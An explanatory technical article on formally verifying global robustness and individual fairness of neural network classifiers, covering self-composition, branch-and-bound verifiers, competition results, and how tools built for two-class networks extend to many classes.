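# Verifying global properties of neural networks with two or more classes: what existing tools can and cannot handle

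## What a global property is and how a verifier proves one

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Testing can't establish this, because even a million tests leave the other inputs unchecked. Most work concerns small sets, typically all the images that differ from a given photograph by a barely visible amount. A global property is a claim about every input in a much larger region, or about every pair of nearby inputs in it. For example, the designers of a collision-avoidance network for aircraft may want it to advise a turn whenever another aircraft is within some range, whatever its position. A bank may want its credit-scoring network to give the same answer to any two applicants who differ only in sex.

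Several tools now prove properties of this kind. Much of that work deals with binary classifiers, and it is not obvious how much of it carries over to networks with more than two classes.

### The network and its classes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers, without loops. Each unit in a layer (a neuron) takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, usually adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. In most networks that verifiers handle, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. A network with m inputs and n classes is a function f from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ, and class(f(x)) is the position of the largest of the n scores for input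 x. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the answer.

For any input, each ReLU is either on (its sum is positive) or off. As long as none of them switches, the network is a linear function, which is easy to reason about. Verification is hard because a network with k ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns.

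Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  and  z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = z₁ + z₂. The first ReLU never changes its input, since x₁ + x₂ cannot be negative. The second is positive only when x₁ exceeds x₂. So y equals 2x₁ when x₁ is the larger input and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, and it ranges from 0 to 2. We can make this a two-class classifier by labeling an input "high" when y is above 1 and "low" otherwise.

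### Local robustness, and why the obvious global version fails

Local robustness is the claim that no small change to one given input alters its predicted class. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, write it as follows. A network f is locally ε-robust at the point x if

for all x′:  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

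The bars stand for a distance, often the largest change in any single input. At the point (0.9, 0.2) in the tiny network, y is 1.8. If ε is 0.1, x₁ stays at 0.8 or more and remains the larger input, so y stays at 1.6 or more and the answer stays "high". At (0.52, 0.2), y is 1.04, and lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces y to 0.84, so the answer changes and the point fails the same test.

Researchers usually report local robustness as a percentage of test inputs, because a classifier can fail at some points and still be useful. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives figures for a network that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The network classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.04% of the test images, a verifier proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value could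 alter the correct answer. The verifier reached no result for another 658 images after 1,000 seconds each.

The obvious way to make the property global is to let x range over the whole region as well:

for all x, x′:  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Any two inputs within distance ε of each other must get the same class. The result is now a yes or a no instead of a percentage, and a single pair within ε that gets different classes makes it a no.

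Almost no real classifier meets the requirement that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class. If the network gives class A at one point of a connected region and class B at another, then any path between them made of steps shorter than ε must include a step where the class changes. The two ends of that step are within ε of each other but have different classes. In the tiny network, for example, (0.499, 0.2) is "low" and (0.501, 0.2) is "high". Shrinking ε does not help, because there is always a closer pair with different classes. Boetius and Leue (2023) note in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that the requirement forces the network to give the same output for all inputs. The argument fails only for a region with gaps, such as one where the relevant inputs are yes-or-no answers and no two settings lie within ε of each other.

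Researchers have repaired the definition in three main ways. Some exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence, some bound how far the outputs may move instead of requiring the class to stay the same, and some allow the network to abstain near a decision boundary. Each repair yields a different theorem, so proving one does not prove the others.

### Two runs instead of one

Refuting global robustness also takes different evidence from refuting local robustness. In the local case, the class of the fixed reference point x is known before the search begins, so running the network once, on some nearby x′, is enough to show a violation. Global robustness has no fixed reference point. As Boetius and Leue explain, a single output therefore can't show a violation, and the evidence is always a pair of inputs and their outputs.

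A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs of a system, and a 2-safety property is a hyperproperty whose violation takes two runs to show. Global robustness is a 2-safety property, and so is the claim that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Some global properties can be refuted by a single input, such as the claim that the network's confidence is above 90% on every input.

Verifiers mostly check claims about a single run of a network. The standard way to check a claim about two runs is self-composition, which joins two copies of the network into one larger network so that a single run covers both. Boetius and Leue add a small hand-built network at each end. The front network takes a point x and a shift τ and outputs the pair x and x + τ, cut off at the edge of the region. The back network outputs a number that is zero or more exactly when the claim holds.

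For the tiny network, take the claim that y changes by no more than 0.2 when neither input changes by more than 0.1. The combined network has four inputs: x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and τ₁ and τ₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. It runs the original network on both points to get y and y′, then outputs 0.2 − |y − y′|. Cut-offs and absolute values are maxima and minima, which ReLUs can compute exactly, so the combined network expresses the claim exactly. The verifier then has to prove an ordinary property of a single network, that its output is never negative on a four-dimensional box.

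That statement is true. On one side of the line x₁ = x₂ the output is 2x₁, which moves by at most 0.2. On the other side it is x₁ + x₂, which moves by at most 0.1 + 0.1. But calculating the range of each copy separately shows only that y and y′ both lie between 0 and 2, so they could differ by 2. This bound is ten times too large because the calculation ignores the fact that the two inputs are neighbours. Keeping that information is the central technical problem for verifiers of 2-safety properties, and Boetius and Leue say that their construction does not remove the need for specialised techniques.

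The second copy also makes verification harder because it doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of possible on/off patterns. A network with 20 ReLUs has at most about a million patterns, and its self-composition has at most about a trillion.

### Bounding and splitting

A verifier can end with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer in the time allowed. It is sound if its proofs are always right, and complete if it always decides the question given enough time. The scoring at VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, shows that the field cares much more about soundness. In 2025, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned none, and a wrong result lost 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

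Verifiers usually obtain a sound proof by over-approximation, which means calculating a simple set that contains every value the network can reach and possibly some it cannot. In the tiny network, z₁ is at most 2 and z₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. The true maximum is 2, because z₁ reaches 2 only at the point (1, 1), where z₂ is zero. The rough bound of 3 is enough to prove that y never exceeds 3.5. It is not enough to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, although this is also true, because the set contains values such as 2.7 that no input produces. Because of these spurious counterexamples, an over-approximation can prove a claim but can never refute one.

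Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into parts, bounding each one, and splitting again wherever the bound is still too loose. It can split on a ReLU. When the second ReLU is off, y equals z₁, and when it is on, y equals 2x₁. Both are at most 2, which is below 2.5, so the proof is finished. Branch and bound can also split the input region. Three boxes are enough here, one with x₁ up to 0.5 and two with x₁ above 0.5, divided at x₂ = 0.5. The same rough bounding method then gives upper bounds on y of 2, 2.5 and 2.5.

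Splitting on ReLUs must eventually end, because once every ReLU has a fixed state the network is linear and standard methods give an exact answer. A verifier that splits this way is therefore complete for ReLU networks. Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph gives 2^3,072 boxes, far too many to check. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits the input ranges for small problems and splits on ReLUs for larger networks.

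Results from the 2026 competition suggest how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, calculates bounds and never splits. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, uses the same software library for bounds and adds branch and bound. On ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. On networks for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127, though the test's designers had already removed the images that a simple bound could handle.

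A verification algorithm can be sound even when the software that implements it is not. Of the 13 tools in that competition, 8 returned at least one result that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding is one source of error, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while real networks run with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result for cases very close to a boundary can depend on how the computer carries out the sum.

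### What verifiers manage on a single run

The competition also provides a point of comparison for the sizes that verifiers of global properties can handle. The sizes below come from the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, and the results come from the 2026 report. "Solved" means that the best tool found a proof or a valid counterexample.

| Test set | Region covered | Inputs | Parameters | Classes | Solved, 2026 |
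|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | parts of the range of flight situations | 5 | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | every state within set limits | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | none | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | surroundings of one image | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | surroundings of one image | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 of 200 |
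| VGGNet16 | surroundings of one image | about 150,000 | 138 million | 1,000 | 18 of 18 |

The perfect score on VGGNet16 slightly overstates what the tools can do, since some of its 18 properties allow a change to only one pixel. The best tool solved only 38 of a harder set of 60 local properties, taken from networks trained to be provably robust.

The first two rows are the most relevant to global properties. ACAS Xu has five possible answers and properties that cover whole regions, and three tools solved all of it. The cersyve properties cover a controller's entire state space. So current verifiers can handle large regions and a handful of classes when the network is small and the property needs only one run of the network.

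None of the five rows compares two runs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, noted that VNN-LIB, the competition's common language for writing properties, could not express hyperproperties, which include such comparisons, without special tooling. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, laid the foundations for a successor that can refer to several applications of one network. The 2026 competition included two new ACAS Xu sets written only in that version, "monotonic" and "isomorphic". Ladner and colleagues do not describe either, but the names suggest comparisons between runs or between networks. The best tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonic properties, and α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 isomorphic ones and refuted the other 4.

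Those networks still have only five inputs and 300 neurons. The gap between local and global verifiers is wider for confidence-based global robustness. Athavale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that local tools can handle thousands of neurons, while global verifiers before theirs could handle at most a few tens.

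## What changes when a network has more than two classes

With two classes, the network's answer depends only on the difference between the two scores, d = s₁ − s₂. The answer is class 1 when d is positive and class 2 when d is negative. (In the tiny network above, the sign of y − 1 determines the class in the same way.) To find two neighbours with different classes, a verifier therefore only has to search for a pair x and x′ with d(x) > 0 and d(x′) < 0. It doesn't need to search for the reverse case separately, because swapping the names of x and x′ gives the same case.

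Some properties exempt an input x if the network has low confidence on it but place no such condition on x′. Swapping x and x′ then changes the property, so the verifier must check two cases. This is still very little work because each case puts only two linear inequalities on the outputs.

With three or more classes, the network predicts class i only if that class's score is higher than all n − 1 other scores, so a single score difference is not enough to determine the prediction. Two runs can also disagree in many more ways, and the simple relationship between scores and probabilities no longer holds.

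### Counting the ways two runs can disagree

The direct approach is to pick a class i for x and a different class k for x′, and prove that no two neighbouring inputs produce that combination. The verifier has to do this for every ordered pair of classes. With n classes there are n(n − 1) pairs, which is 20 for five classes, 90 for ten and 999,000 for a thousand. If the property treats x and x′ alike, the swapping argument halves these numbers, but a thousand classes still require 499,500 proofs.

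Each of these questions has a form that verifiers handle well, because "class i wins on x" is a list of n − 1 linear inequalities, sᵢ(x) ≥ sⱼ(x) for every other class j. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) ask a similar question about two different networks, such as an original and a pruned copy, running on the same input. For each ordered pair of classes, their tool VeryDiff checks whether class i can win in the original while class k outscores it in the copy. Class k doesn't have to win in the copy. If class i loses there, some class must have outscored it, so checking every k covers every case. TwoSafe, the global robustness tool that Athavale and colleagues presented in 2026, also goes through the ordered pairs.

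The alternative is to run n queries, one for each class i against all the others. Each query checks whether some input x that the network assigns to class i has a neighbour x′ on which the highest of the other scores reaches sᵢ(x′). The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues works this way. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) also defines global robustness for one class at a time.

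With a thousand classes, asking one question per class means 1,000 questions instead of 999,000, but each one contains a maximum over n − 1 scores. Class i wins if its score exceeds every other score, and loses if any one of these n − 1 inequalities fails. A verifier can check each rival class separately, which brings back the n(n − 1) cases, or compute the maximum inside the network using the identity max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). Each comparison then adds one ReLU, so each question needs n − 2 extra ReLUs, which is 8 for ten classes and 998 for a thousand. With two classes there is only one rival score, so there is no maximum to compute.

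The number of pairs is a poor guide to running time. Many pairs are easy, because a rough bound may show that class k scores below class i on the whole region. But a verifier that splits the region may have to repeat the checks on every piece, so a five-class network and a thousand pieces could mean 20,000 checks. For five or ten classes, the pairs add work, but the number of ReLUs usually matters more, since the number of possible on/off patterns grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of classes. For a thousand classes, the pairs are a serious obstacle by themselves. At one second each, 999,000 checks take more than eleven days, even if the verifier never splits the region.

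### From scores to probabilities

Confidence-based properties also depend on how strongly the network favours its answer. The formula for softmax is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues rewrite this using the sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at t = 0. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(sᵢ) gives

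pᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ − L), where L = ln(sum of exp(sⱼ) over all j ≠ i)

Softmax gives the first class a probability of p₁ = sigmoid(s₁ − L), where L is the log-sum-exp of the other scores. With two classes the sum has only one term, so L is the other score and p₁ = sigmoid(s₁ − s₂) exactly. Scores of (2, 1), for example, give a probability of sigmoid(1), or about 0.731. Because the sigmoid is always increasing, any threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the score difference. A probability of at least 0.9, for example, means a difference of at least ln 9, or about 2.2. A verifier can therefore check a linear condition on the scores and ignore softmax.

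With more classes, L depends on all the other scores, but it can't stray far from the highest of them. Call that highest score M. The sum has n − 1 terms, all positive, and the largest is exp(M). The sum is therefore at least exp(M) and at most (n − 1)·exp(M), and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ L ≤ M + ln(n − 1)

For the predicted class, sᵢ − M is the margin, the highest score minus the second highest. The probability of the predicted class must then satisfy

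sigmoid(margin − ln(n − 1)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ sigmoid(margin)

The probability equals the lower bound when all the other classes have the same score. It approaches the upper bound when one other class has a close score and the rest score far lower. With two classes, ln(n − 1) is zero, so the two bounds are equal.

The lower bound should subtract ln(n − 1) from the margin M. The formula in the 2024 paper has no brackets around M + log(n − 1), so read literally, it adds the logarithm instead. For three classes with scores (2, 1, 0), the margin is 1 and the true probability is 0.665. Adding ln 2 gives a bound of 0.845, which is above the true probability, while subtracting it gives 0.576. The proof in the paper's appendix works only with the subtraction.

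### Margin and probability measure different things

The scores (2, 1) and (2, 1, 0) have the same margin, but the third class lowers the top class's probability from 0.731 to 0.665. The margin depends only on the top class and the runner-up, and exp(margin) is the ratio of their probabilities. Probability confidence is the top class's share of the total probability, so every other class reduces it.

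A margin of ln 9 makes the top class nine times as probable as the runner-up, however many classes there are. With two classes, the top class has probability 0.9. With five, the other four could all be equally probable, which would make the top class's probability as low as 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69. With ten, it could be as low as 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5. The table gives this lower bound for networks with more classes, and its last column gives the margin at which the bound equals 0.9.

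| Classes | Ordered pairs of classes | Lowest possible probability of the predicted class | Lowest probability at a margin of ln 9 | Margin that guarantees a probability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 4.39 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 6.79 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 9.10 |

Margin and probability can rank two inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a three-class network gives scores of (2, 1, −10) on one input and (1.2, 0, 0) on another. The margins are 1 and 1.2, but the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.624. A rule that covers inputs with a margin of at least 1.1 includes only the second input, while one that requires a probability of at least 0.7 includes only the first. This can't happen with two classes, because the probability depends only on the margin and increases with it.

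Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define confidence as the margin, while Athavale and colleagues define it as the softmax probability in both of their papers. Two theorems that guarantee robustness "for confident inputs" can therefore cover different inputs. A guarantee under one definition can be converted to the other, but the converted guarantee may cover fewer inputs. Robustness for every input with a margin of at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)) implies robustness for every input with a probability of at least τ. Conversely, robustness for every input with a probability of at least τ only implies robustness for inputs with a margin of at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)) + ln(n − 1), where n is the number of classes. For ten classes and τ = 0.9, these margins are 2.20 and 4.39.

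Converting probability to margin helps a verifier because it removes softmax from the problem. Teuber and colleagues prove that the conversion works for any number of classes when τ is at least one half. If the top class has a probability of at least τ, the other classes share at most 1 − τ, so the top class is at least τ/(1 − τ) times as probable as any rival. The logarithm of that ratio is the required margin. TwoSafe uses the same conversion.

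A proof obtained this way is sound, because the margin condition includes every input that meets the probability condition. It also includes other inputs, which can lead to spurious counterexamples. In a ten-class network with a threshold of 0.9, the verifier may report an input that has a margin of ln 9 but a probability of only 0.5. The property does not apply to that input, so it is not a real counterexample. The problem shrinks as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.99, an input that meets the margin condition has a probability of at least 0.96 with five classes and 0.92 with ten. According to Teuber and colleagues, this approximation is always more precise than the 2024 one, whose error also grows with the number of outputs.

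When a proof succeeds, this looseness makes the result stronger than the stated theorem. A TwoSafe proof at a threshold of 0.9 rules out disagreements for every input with a margin of at least ln 9. In a five-class network, that includes some inputs whose top class has a probability of only 0.69.

### Inputs below one half

With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is never below 0.5, but with n classes it can fall to 1/n, when all the scores are equal. It can be below 0.5 even when one class scores well above the others. For example, if one of ten classes scores 2 and the other nine score 0, the top class is more than seven times as probable as any other, but its probability is only 0.45.

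The definitions of confidence-based robustness allow any threshold above zero, but the methods for proving it are more restrictive. Teuber and colleagues require a threshold of at least 0.5, as does TwoSafe. The 2024 method guarantees its result only for inputs whose approximated confidence is above 0.5. With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 on the exact confidence excludes only ties. But an input to a ten-class network can have a confidence of 0.45, and no guarantee that starts at 0.5 covers it.

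One half is a good choice because a threshold of 0.5 or more exempts the decision boundary from the property. Two classes tie for first place there, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 may not exempt the boundary. If the other classes have negligible probability, the tied classes each have a probability of almost 0.5, and a pair of inputs on either side of the boundary breaks the property.

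A lower threshold could still work for a particular network if, at every boundary, the probability is split among three or more classes so that the top one stays below 0.4, but the margin conversion can't prove this. For τ = 0.4, ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is about −0.4, and the winning class's margin is always above that. The verifier would therefore exempt no inputs and would have to prove the version of global robustness that almost no classifier satisfies.

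The gap in TwoSafe is partly due to how TwoSafe states its result. A threshold of 0.55 corresponds to a margin of about 0.2. A proof at that threshold rules out disagreements for all inputs with at least that margin, including the ten-class input with a margin of 2 and a probability of 0.45. Stating the theorem in terms of margins would make this coverage explicit.

The restriction excludes more inputs in the 2024 method, because its equations replace softmax with the lower bound. Ignoring the small error in approximating the sigmoid, the approximated confidence exceeds 0.5 only when the margin exceeds ln(n − 1). With ten classes, if only one other class has a significant probability, an input with a margin just below ln 9 has a true probability of almost 0.9, but the guarantee does not cover it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid this problem by using the margin directly in their definition,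 which accepts any positive threshold, however many classes there are.

### Merging classes into "class i or not"

One way to reuse a tool for two-class networks is to merge all classes except class i. The user adds a small layer to the trained network so that it has only two outputs, "class i" and "not i". The layer has to be added to the original network because a proof about a new two-class network trained for the same task would not apply to the original.

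The merged network needs a score for "not i". Two natural choices are the highest of the other scores and their log-sum-exp, which amounts to adding up their probabilities. Neither choice always preserves both the answer and the confidence. Suppose the scores are (2, 1.5, 1.5), so that the network answers class 1 with a probability of 0.45. Taking the highest rival score keeps the answer but raises the probability to 0.62. Adding up the rival probabilities keeps the 0.45 but changes the answer to "not 1", because the other two classes together have a probability of 0.55.

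Taking the highest score is the better choice for a verifier because ReLUs can compute it exactly and, whenever class i wins, it preserves both the answer and the margin of that class. A proof for one merged network then shows that no small change moves a confident class-i input to another class, but it does not rule out movement among the other classes. For example, if a collision-avoidance network has separate classes for left and right turns, merging them into "turn" makes a switch from left to right undetectable.

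Repeating the proof for every class closes this gap. If x and x′ get different classes, x belongs to some class i and x′ does not, so the merged network for class i also puts them in different classes. Together the n proofs establish the full multi-class property, with confidence measured by the margin. But these are the same n questions as before, each with its maximum, so merging has not made the problem easier.

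Merging the other classes into one also loses detail. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that a designer might accept a change in classification from dog to cat but not from dog to truck, and they define a targeted version of their property for such cases. The merged check for "dog" fails if the classification can change to cat, even if it can never change to truck.

A two-class tool run unchanged on the merged network may also report false violations, because it checks inputs on which "not i" wins confidently even if no single class does. For example, scores of (0, 3, 2.9) give "not 1" a margin of 3, but class 2 leads class 3 by only 0.1. A property that requires a margin of 1 in the original network exempts this input. The two-class tool may still report a violation if a neighbour of the input belongs to class 1. The user can avoid this by checking only the inputs on which class i wins.

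That fix is not enough if the property requires confidence on both inputs, as in one of the two versions TwoSafe checks. The input with scores (0, 3, 2.9) could then be x′, and the merged network would again count it as confident. A successful proof would still be valid for the original network, but a counterexample might not be. The exact condition on x′ depends on which class wins there and compares that class's score with all the others, so the verifier has to go back to ordered pairs of classes.

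## Fairness verifiers for two-outcome decisions

The decisions that fairness researchers study usually have two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. Individual fairness requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get the same decision. Over a whole input domain D, it reads

for all x, x′ in D:  x and x′ agree on every unprotected attribute  ⇒  class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

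This is a 2-safety property, and it is global because it covers every possible person in D. In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020), John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha presented what they believed was the first verifier for this property. Their method handles linear and kernel classifiers, which are simpler than neural networks.

Individual fairness avoids part of the boundary problem because it compares two people who differ only in the protected attribute. That attribute has no values in between, so no series of small steps connects a man to a woman with the same record. A network may approve loans above some income and refuse them below it, as long as the cut-off is the same for both sexes.

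The cut-off must be exactly the same, though. If it is 30,000 for men and 30,001 for women, every income in between gives a violation. If the domain only includes incomes in whole thousands, no applicant has an income in between, so the same network would pass.

Some tools also check a relaxed version, in which the other attributes may differ slightly. This brings back the boundary problem. If ages may differ by five years, for example, a network passes only if age never changes its decision.

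Most experiments use the same few datasets. The table gives the versions that Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, used.

| Dataset | People | Attributes | What the network predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk | age |
| Adult | 32,561 | 13 | whether a person in the US census earns over $50,000 | gender |
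| COMPAS | 6,172 | 6 | whether a defendant will reoffend | race |
| Bank Marketing | 45,000 | 16 | whether a client will take out a term deposit | age |

### Splitting the domain and pruning the network

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) starts from self-composition. It encodes two copies of the network as logical formulas and uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for two people who differ only in the protected attribute and get different decisions. On its own, Z3 settled only one of the paper's 25 networks in 30 hours.

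Fairify makes the problem smaller in three steps:

1. It divides each attribute with a wide range into intervals and combines them into parts of the domain. One part of Adult, for example, covers people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, with further limits on education and other attributes.
2. For each part, it calculates the range of every neuron. A neuron whose weighted sum can't be positive always outputs zero there, so Fairify deletes it. This doesn't change the network's answers within that part.
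3. It passes the two smaller copies to Z3, with a limit of 100 seconds per part.

In the Adult part above, pruning removed 86% of one network's neurons, and Fairify found a counterexample in 21 seconds. The counterexample is two people aged 89 who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. Few such people exist, but the property applies to them too.

If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify tries a riskier kind of pruning. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs, finds the neurons that never switch on, and removes those whose values also look small compared with those of active neurons. The removed neurons might still switch on for some other input, so a proof applies to the pruned network but not necessarily to the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead of the original.

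Biswas and Rajan ran Fairify for up to 30 minutes per network and got an answer for 19 of the 25 networks, which have at most a few hundred neurons each. They then gave the other six an hour each, with smaller parts and a longer limit per part, and got answers for three more. Fairify found all 22 of these networks unfair, so it did not prove any of the 25 fair.

A single counterexample settles the question, so these 22 answers required much less work than 22 proofs would have. On the Adult networks, Fairify got through less than 5% of the 16,000 parts in the first 30 minutes. The average time per part ranged from about one second to four minutes across all the networks. On one German Credit network, Fairify finished every part, certifying 199 as fair and finding counterexamples in the other two.

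### Certifying a share of the domain

A network with a few unfair decisions may still be fair for almost everyone, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show this. FairQuant reports how much of the domain it can certify. For each part of the domain, it bounds the network's output for each protected group. If both ranges lie above zero or both lie below, everyone in the part gets the same decision (positive above zero, negative below), so the part is fair. If one range lies above zero and the other below, every pair in the part is unfair. Otherwise, FairQuant cuts the part in half along the attribute that seems to affect the output most and checks each half.

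Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which gives 30 pairs of applicants. The first bounds are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men, so the whole domain is undecided. For scores of 4 and 5, the bounds are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. All these applicants get a positive decision, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. The next split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, bringing the total to 60%. Checking all 30 pairs by hand shows that 24 are fair, so further splitting can certify at most 80%.

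The certified share is a lower bound on the fair share of the domain. FairQuant counts every possible input equally, but real applicants may be concentrated in the undecided parts, so the certified share doesn't measure the share of applicants covered.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, including the 25 from the Fairify study, and FairQuant finished each within its 30-minute limit.

| Dataset | Networks | Hidden neurons | Time | Certified share |
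|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 18 to 300 | 0.4 to 71 seconds | 84% to 96% |
| German Credit | 5 | 9 to 124 | 0.3 to 32 seconds | 33% to 99.8% |
| Adult | 12 | 10 to 200 | 1 second to 8 minutes | 19% to 91% |
| COMPAS | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 0.01 to 101 seconds | 97% to 98% |

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks in the comparison, and Fairify found them for 20. The shares of the input domain they certified differed even more. On one German Credit network, Fairify split the domain into 201 parts and stopped work on a part once it found a counterexample there. This happened in 194 parts, so it certified 3% of the domain. FairQuant certified 58% in seven seconds.

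The COMPAS results extend verification from networks with a few hundred neurons to ones with 10,000, but the domain may have been tiny. On all seven networks, each counterexample accounts for exactly 0.16% of the domain, or 1/625. This suggests that there were only about 625 pairs of people to compare, few enough to check by running the network on each one. The Adult results are a better guide to difficult cases. On that dataset, FairQuant left 81% of the domain undecided for a network with 128 neurons.

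Because FairQuant bounds the two groups separately, it also can't certify some parts of the input space where the network is fair. For example, a network that ignores sex and approves every loan above a certain income is fair, but any part that contains the cut-off includes both approvals and refusals, so FairQuant can't certify that part. With continuous attributes, more splitting shrinks these parts but never eliminates them. Fairify can certify them because Z3 analyzes the two copies of the network together.

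General-purpose verifiers can also refute fairness. Kim and colleagues joined two copies of a network and ran α,β-CROWN on the combined network. The verifier found counterexamples in seconds but didn't measure how widespread the unfairness was.

### Training networks to be fair

Because so many trained networks are unfair, an obvious response is to change the training. The simplest way to satisfy the exact property is to leave out the protected attribute, since a network's output can't depend on an input it never receives. Khedr and Shoukry (2022) warn in *CertiFair* that this doesn't remove discrimination, because other attributes may predict the missing one. Individual fairness as defined above does not detect that problem.

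CertiFair combines a verifier with a training method. The verifier joins two copies of the network, as Fairify does, and gives the result to PeregriNN, a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks. The training method adds a penalty based on an upper bound on how far the network's outputs for two people can differ.

Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network is fair if this bound reaches zero, but that guarantee is of little practical use. To make the bound easy to calculate, they drop the condition that the two people must be similar, so a bound of zero means that everyone in the domain gets the same output. Proving that a useful network is fair therefore requires running the verifier after training.

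They tested networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons and measured the share of parts (combinations of categorical values) with no counterexample. For the exact property on Adult, the penalty raised this share from 1.8% to 97.9%, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.3%. On German Credit the share rose from 14.8% to 92.6%, and on COMPAS from 47.2% to 100%. They don't report how long verification took.

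CertiFair also reached 100% on Adult for the relaxed property, with 82.3% accuracy. If the numerical attributes are continuous and can vary freely within each part, this result means that the network decides using only the categorical attributes.

Khedr and Shoukry also compared global fairness with fairness around the training examples. With a tolerance of 0.03, they certified the neighbourhoods of all the training examples but only 66% of the parts of the domain, so checking only around the training examples can miss unfair treatment elsewhere. With a tolerance of 0.02, they certified just 6.6% of the parts. For a single network, the certified share can't rise with the tolerance, because a larger tolerance only adds pairs to check, so the two figures may come from different networks.

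In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) try to make verification after training unnecessary. They start with a network whose weights are random but close to zero, and use Fairify to prove that it is fair. This worked for all six of their datasets and took 2 to 38 minutes. During training, they randomly replace some people's protected attribute with another value. They choose the replacement probability so that, on average, the updates don't make the network depend on that attribute.

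The proof shows only that a training update preserves fairness in expectation, using a linear approximation for small updates, so it is weaker than the title suggests. Actual updates vary around their average, and even a small remaining dependence can give two groups slightly different cut-offs.

Zhang and Sun checked the trained networks by changing the protected attribute of each person in the test data, and no decision changed. They report no Fairify proofs for these networks, so the direct evidence covers only the people in the test data. Accuracy was 83.2% on Adult, compared with 83.3% with ordinary training, and 67.8% on COMPAS, compared with 72.5%.

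Their comparison with an already trained network, AC7, also misreports Fairify's results. They write that Fairify refuted 15 parts of its domain and took 178 minutes. According to Biswas and Rajan, Fairify certified those 15 parts as fair, and 178 seconds was the average time per part.

### From two outcomes to three

These tools are limited to two outcomes by the way each method represents the decision and by the choice of experiments. The idea of fairness itself does not impose this limit, because "the same decision" makes sense for any number of outcomes.

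| Method | Fairness definition | What the method checks | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues | any number of classes | the sign of one output | not on neural networks |
| Fairify | any number of classes | the sign of one score, or which of two scores is higher | two outcomes |
| CertiFair | written for two; the authors say the framework supports more | whether one output is above 0.5 | two outcomes |
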